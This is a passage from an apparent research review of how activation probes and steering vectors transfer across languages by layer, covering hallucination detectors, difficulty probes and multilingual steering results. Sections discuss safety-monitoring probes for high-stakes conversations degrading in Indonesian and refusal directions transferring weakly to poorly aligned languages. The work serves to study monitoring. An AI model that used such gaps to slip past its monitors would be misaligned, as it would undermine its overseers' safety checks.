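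Low steering success in a target language can also reflect how well the model writes in that language. When asked directly for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one 20.8% of the time and Ministral 61.1%, and steering into Bengali also worked better in Ministral. A failure to steer Bengali text is therefore weak evidence that Bengali lacks the shared direction.

### The best layer depends on what is steered

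The right answer to some questions depends on the language they are asked in; someone who asks for the emergency number in Greek probably doesn't want the American one. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) compared two kinds of steering on such questions and on general knowledge questions, in six languages, using Gemma 3 12B. English steering adds the average difference between activations for English questions and for their translations. Cultural steering adds the average difference between activations for questions that state a cultural context, such as "in Greece", and for the same questions without it.

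In a sweep across the layers of a version of the model trained further on translated instructions, English steering helped general knowledge most at layer 20 of 48 (relative depth 0.42), and cultural steering helped local questions most at layer 28 (0.58). The two steering vectors point in similar directions in the shallower layers and are closest to perpendicular at layer 28, so cultural steering should interfere least with general knowledge there.

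The peak for cultural steering is easier to trust than the peak for English steering. Even at a middle layer, cultural steering raised accuracy on local questions from 46.9% to 48.1%, whereas English steering raised general knowledge scores by only 0.2 points in this model and 0.3 in the original one. Han and colleagues report a similar trend by layer on their test data, but with gains this small, the exact peak layer could easily change.

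English steering is also nearly the same as the mean shifting that Xiao and colleagues used to correct their probes, although Han and colleagues add twice the difference. The correction helped probes in Qwen2.5-7B far more in the early layers than in the middle, whereas adding a similar vector to Gemma as it runs helps most near the middle. The models and tasks differ, but another plausible reason for the contrast is that an English probe depends on other languages' activations resembling English ones at the layer it reads, while the model's early layers have learned to process those languages without any shift.

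The gap between layers 20 and 28 shows that two interventions in the same network can have different best layers. It doesn't measure transfer, because neither vector was used to test whether a property direction found in English works in another language. The layers at which different languages' directions are most similar may also depend on the property. In Gemma 4 31B, for example, the Africa–West directions differ most between languages around the middle layers.

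Researchers often use probes to decide where to steer. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built sentiment directions for Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B from lists of positive and negative words, either in English only or in 11 languages. They ranked layers by how well a probe could separate the positive words from the negative ones. They then steered at all layers, the top-ranked half or the top-ranked five, and kept whichever option worked best for each model, target language and type of word list.

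This allows the best set of layers to differ between English and multilingual directions, but it doesn't independently measure how well steering works at each layer. If the layers were chosen by probe score, a finding that steering works where probes do well partly results from how the layers were chosen. An independent test would have to steer at one layer at a time, including layers where probes score poorly.

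The multilingual directions outperformed the English ones for most languages with moderate or small amounts of training data. Laurent and colleagues attribute this partly to length, because the longer English vectors could overwhelm the model's representations of these languages and make its output collapse. So an English direction could fail at a layer because it is too strong there, even if it points the right way.

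Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, reports that steering directions for refusing harmful requests transfer between many languages, but to varying degrees, and only weakly for poorly aligned languages.

### Steering and the middle-layer peak

Steering gives good evidence that languages share directions that models use, and some of that evidence comes from middle layers. The evidence that transfer peaks there is much weaker. The syllogism and figurative-language studies steered mostly at middle layers, so they are poor tests of whether other layers would work better. The negation study compared layers and found that steering worked best at a relative depth of about 0.3, earlier than most of the transfer peaks for probes.

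A steering peak in the middle layers is evidence of a shared representation there only if cross-language steering falls further behind within-language steering towards both ends of the network. In the negation study, the two had similar effects from a relative depth of 0.10 to 0.55, and a feature chosen in English worked in seven other languages at 0.12. For negation, there is therefore little sign that English directions fail in early layers because the languages differ. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test layers beyond 0.55, where probe transfer often declines, so cross-language steering could still fall behind there.

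## What is lost when the layer is chosen on English data

People who build probes often have labelled data only in English, so they use the layer where the probe scores best on English. The three views have different implications for this choice. If the middle layers hold a shared representation, or one close to English, a middle layer should be a fairly safe default, even when a later layer scores slightly better in English. If there is no fixed middle window, no default is safe, and finding a good layer requires testing.

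### Two costs for the difficulty probes

In their preprint, Civelli and colleagues estimated how much lower a probe for maths difficulty scores in other languages when its layer is chosen by performance in the training language. For each training language, they took the layer where the probe did best on that language and tested the probe from that layer on the other 20 languages. They then averaged how far each score fell below the highest score that the same pair of training and test languages reached at any layer.

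To measure the opposite loss, they took the layer that was most often best for transfer from a given language and calculated how far same-language performance at that layer fell below its maximum. The third column below is the second minus the fourth.

| Model | Transfer at each pair's best layer | Transfer at the best same-language layer | Cost to transfer | Cost within a language of using the best transfer layer |
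|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.606 | 0.177 | 0.014 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.579 | 0.192 | 0.010 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.783 | 0.669 | 0.114 | 0.015 |

In every model, the loss from transfer between languages is at least seven times the loss within a language. The distance between the two languages' best layers doesn't predict the loss. The best layers are about six layers apart on average in both Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but the loss from transfer is twice as large in Qwen, even though six layers are a much smaller share of its depth.

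These losses are averages over 21 training languages, so they aren't specific to English. But in LLaMA-3.1-8B, the best same-language layers cluster tightly around layer 30, so a layer chosen on English data would probably be near 30 too.

Both losses are also somewhat overestimated. Each is the maximum of a curve minus another value on the same curve, so it can't be negative, and noise alone would make it positive. The within-language losses are small enough that much of them could be noise. The transfer loss is too large for that, but it is measured against the best layer for each pair of languages, chosen separately. However, Spearman's correlation ignores offsets, so the loss could be larger for a probe with a fixed threshold.

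The English scores are little help in choosing a layer because the same-language curve is so flat. With about 1,000 test problems, a correlation of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.01, almost as large as the 0.014 gap between the two layers. Comparing layers on the same problems is more precise than that standard error suggests, but a researcher would still be choosing layer 30 for a very small gain.

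One remedy would be to choose the earliest layer whose English score is close to the best. For maths difficulty, that would move the choice towards the transfer peak. For truth, it could select a layer where the probe fails even in English, since Poulis and colleagues' early-layer truth probes were almost perfect on simple English statements but failed on negated ones. A layer with a high English score can therefore be too late or too early. English data with varied wording would at least reveal which layers are too early.

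For steering, English data may be a better guide to which layers to use. Nguyen and colleagues used English sentences to choose the layers for their negation directions, and the directions worked well in other languages at those layers.

### High-stakes probes in Indonesian

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (relative depth 0.39), which the researchers had chosen by cross-validation with an early version of the probe. They trained the probes on synthetic texts and tested them on real conversations and other outside datasets, where the average AUROC was above 0.91.

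Wiryadi (2026) translated the test sets into Indonesian, which was absent from the training data, and applied probes of this kind without retraining. Average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B (relative depth 0.38) and from 0.897 to 0.887 at layer 32 of Gemma 3 12B (0.67). Both losses are about 1%, compared with 6–13% when the probes moved from synthetic training texts to realistic ones.

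This result is encouraging for the two layers, but it isn't a clean test of an English-trained probe, because McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o vary the language of the training texts as well as their tone and length. A probe trained on several languages is less likely to rely on features specific to English. The results also cover only one layer per model, so they can't show whether these layers transfer better than others. Wiryadi doesn't explain in the abstract how the layers were chosen.

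A constant offset between English and Indonesian scores does not change AUROC within either language, but it changes how often a monitoring system with a fixed threshold raises false alarms. Suppose the scores for harmless conversations follow a normal distribution, and a developer sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless English conversations trigger an alarm. If every Indonesian score is higher by half a standard deviation, 3.4% of harmless Indonesian conversations will trigger one.

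### Hallucination detectors at the final layer

Detectors that read the final layer do much worse. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to tell whether answers from four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, were correct or made up. These detectors read last-layer activations at the first token of the answer. The researchers chose this layer in advance because earlier work had found no gain from using others. But a layer that works as well as any other for detection within one language may still transfer poorly to other languages.

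The table shows AUROC, averaged over the four models, for detectors that read the attention block's output. The first number in each cell is for a detector trained on the target language, and the second is for one trained on English.

| Questions | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.52 |
| Countries | 0.88 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.56 |
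| Official languages | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| Science (multiple choice) | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.64 / 0.62 | – |
| Humanities (multiple choice) | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.60 | – |

On the factual questions in the first three rows, English-trained detectors are close to chance in Urdu. Detectors trained on Urdu score between 0.70 and 0.86, so the activations do contain the information.

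The losses are much smaller on multiple-choice questions. In German, the same-language detectors score about the same on capitals and on both multiple-choice sets, but the English-trained detector loses 12 points on capitals and only 3 or 4 on multiple choice. This is likely because the models had to name capitals in the language of the question, but answered multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D in every language. If late layers are already preparing output in a particular language, identical answer letters should help an English-trained detector work in other languages. The evidence is only suggestive, since the questions differ in other ways too.

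Datta and colleagues explain the failure with a one-dimensional example. In English, made-up answers lie around −5 and correct ones around 5, while in Urdu, made-up answers lie around 10 and correct ones around −10. The two kinds of answer are easy to separate within each language, but the English threshold gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong, and the AUROC would be close to 0. The observed average AUROCs lie between 0.52 and 0.70, which looks more like a signal that is mostly lost than one that is reversed.

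An offset could be part of the cause, even though the measure is AUROC. Unlike linear probes, these detectors have a hidden layer of 256 units, so an offset can shift some scores more than others and change their order.

Training on all the languages together removed most of the loss. On capitals, the average AUROC was 0.72 in German, 0.68 in Hindi, 0.71 in Bengali and 0.67 in Urdu, within three points of the same-language detectors. This result shows that enough labelled data can make up for a layer that transfers badly. It doesn't show that the final layer has a direction common to all five languages, because a network with a hidden layer can learn a different rule for each.

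### Combining layers instead of choosing one

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) built hallucination detectors for English and Arabic without choosing a single layer, using features from across the network. They sampled every second layer and measured how much the activations and attention changed from one sampled layer to the next. They also used features of the probabilities that the model gave to its output tokens. Before testing transfer, they rescaled each feature separately in each language to the same bell-shaped distribution, which removes constant differences between the languages.

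The table shows AUROC on translated versions of the same questions, with the training language first.

| Model | English → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic | Arabic → English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
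| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

In Phi-4-mini, English-trained detectors do about as well on Arabic as Arabic-trained ones. They lose only 3 or 4 points in Aya and Qwen, but in SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, they lose 36 points and fall below chance. The test sets have fewer than 200 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the drop in SILMA is too large to dismiss.

Using many layers and removing offsets doesn't guarantee transfer. These features measure how much the activations change between layers rather than which way they point, so the results don't show whether the two languages share a direction. They do show that a method that transfers in one model may not transfer in another. Aya also loses little from English to Arabic but 26 points from Arabic to English, so good transfer one way doesn't imply good transfer the other way.

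### Layers chosen for Hinglish

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested linear hallucination probes on Hinglish questions, made by replacing some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi questions with English ones. The probes read the last token of either the prompt or the model's answer. The last column shows how far the English-trained probe scores below a Hinglish-trained probe at its own best layer.

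| Model | Token | Layer of the English-trained probe | Relative depth | AUROC on Hinglish | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | 0.898 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | 0.924 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | Prompt | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | 0.917 | −0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | Answer | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.939 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | 15 of 28 | 0.54 | 0.876 | 0.086 |
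| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer | 27 of 28 | 0.96 | 0.934 | 0.046 |

The losses are mostly small, even at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen. A late layer is evidently not always a bad choice, at least for text that contains some English.

Singh describes each layer as the best-performing one for the training language, which could mean the layer that scored best on English or the one that transferred best to Hinglish. If it scored best on English, the table is evidence that English data can lead to a good layer. If it transferred best to Hinglish, the scores are slightly inflated and are not evidence about choosing a layer on English data.

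The layer curves, which are for probes trained and tested on the same kind of text, rise steeply in the first few layers and then level off. Where the curves are flat, small differences determine which layer scores best. This may be why the layers in the table vary so much, with one Hindi-trained probe using layer 2.

Two features of the data make transfer look easier than it is. All the Hinglish questions come from Hindi questions in the training data, and about half of them also have an English version there. A probe can therefore learn which questions a model tends to get wrong. This could also partly explain why Hindi-trained probes did better on Hinglish than English-trained ones in all six comparisons. The classes are also very unequal. Mistral answered fewer than 1% of the Hinglish questions correctly by Singh's measure, so its AUROC depends on at most about 20 correct answers.

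### What a sound choice of layer needs

None of these detector studies compares transfer from English across all layers, so they don't show how much a better layer would have helped. Once the activations are stored, training linear probes for that comparison takes little computing; Singh's took minutes on an ordinary processor. The comparison should score each layer on the target language as well as on English.

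That requires labelled examples in the target language, though perhaps not many. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.08 with 32 examples, half of them positive, and about 0.02 with 500. So a few dozen examples can rule out a layer where an English-trained detector is close to chance, but they can't rank layers that differ by two or three points. McKenzie and colleagues found that continuing to train a probe on 32 labelled examples from a new dataset improved it. Their examples came from a new domain rather than a new language, but Ramos Fernandez's brief retraining on a target language also helped.

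Translation can provide more labelled examples when the label depends only on the text. A hard maths problem is still hard in Thai, and a high-stakes request is still high-stakes in Indonesian. Hallucination labels don't carry over, because a model may answer a question correctly in English and wrongly in Hindi, and someone has to check the answers again in each language.

A fair estimate of how well the chosen layer works requires a test set separate from the examples used to choose it. If ten layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and are measured on 32 examples with independent errors, the best of the ten will score about 0.92 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller in practice. Translations of the same text also need to stay together, either in the test set or among the examples used to choose the layer.

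Comparing an English-trained probe with one trained in the target language shows how much a better choice of layer could gain. For the Bengali science questions, the English-trained detector scored 0.62 and the Bengali-trained one 0.64, so there is little left to recover at the final layer. For official languages in Urdu, the gap was 34 points. Making this comparison at every layer takes more data than choosing a layer, because it requires training new probes.

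After choosing a layer, a developer still has to set the threshold. Subtracting the difference between the two languages' mean activations needs no labels, but it can cause errors when the property is more common in one language than in the other. By Singh's measure, Llama-3.1-8B answered 86% of the English questions correctly and 24% of the Hindi ones. Suppose that correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1 in both languages, so that a threshold of 0 separates them. The average score is then 0.73 in English and −0.52 in Hindi. Matching the averages adds 1.25 to every Hindi score, which raises the wrong answers from −1 to 0.25, so they are classified as correct. A few labelled Hindi answers would reveal the mistake.

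A developer with no labelled examples in Telugu, but some in Spanish and Chinese, could choose the layer where an English-trained probe works best on those two languages and use it for Telugu. This would probably work for maths difficulty, because the best transfer layers lie in a narrow band across language pairs. It is riskier for a property like the entity types that Said and Shock tested in Gemma 4 31B, where Yoruba didn't follow the same pattern as Finnish.
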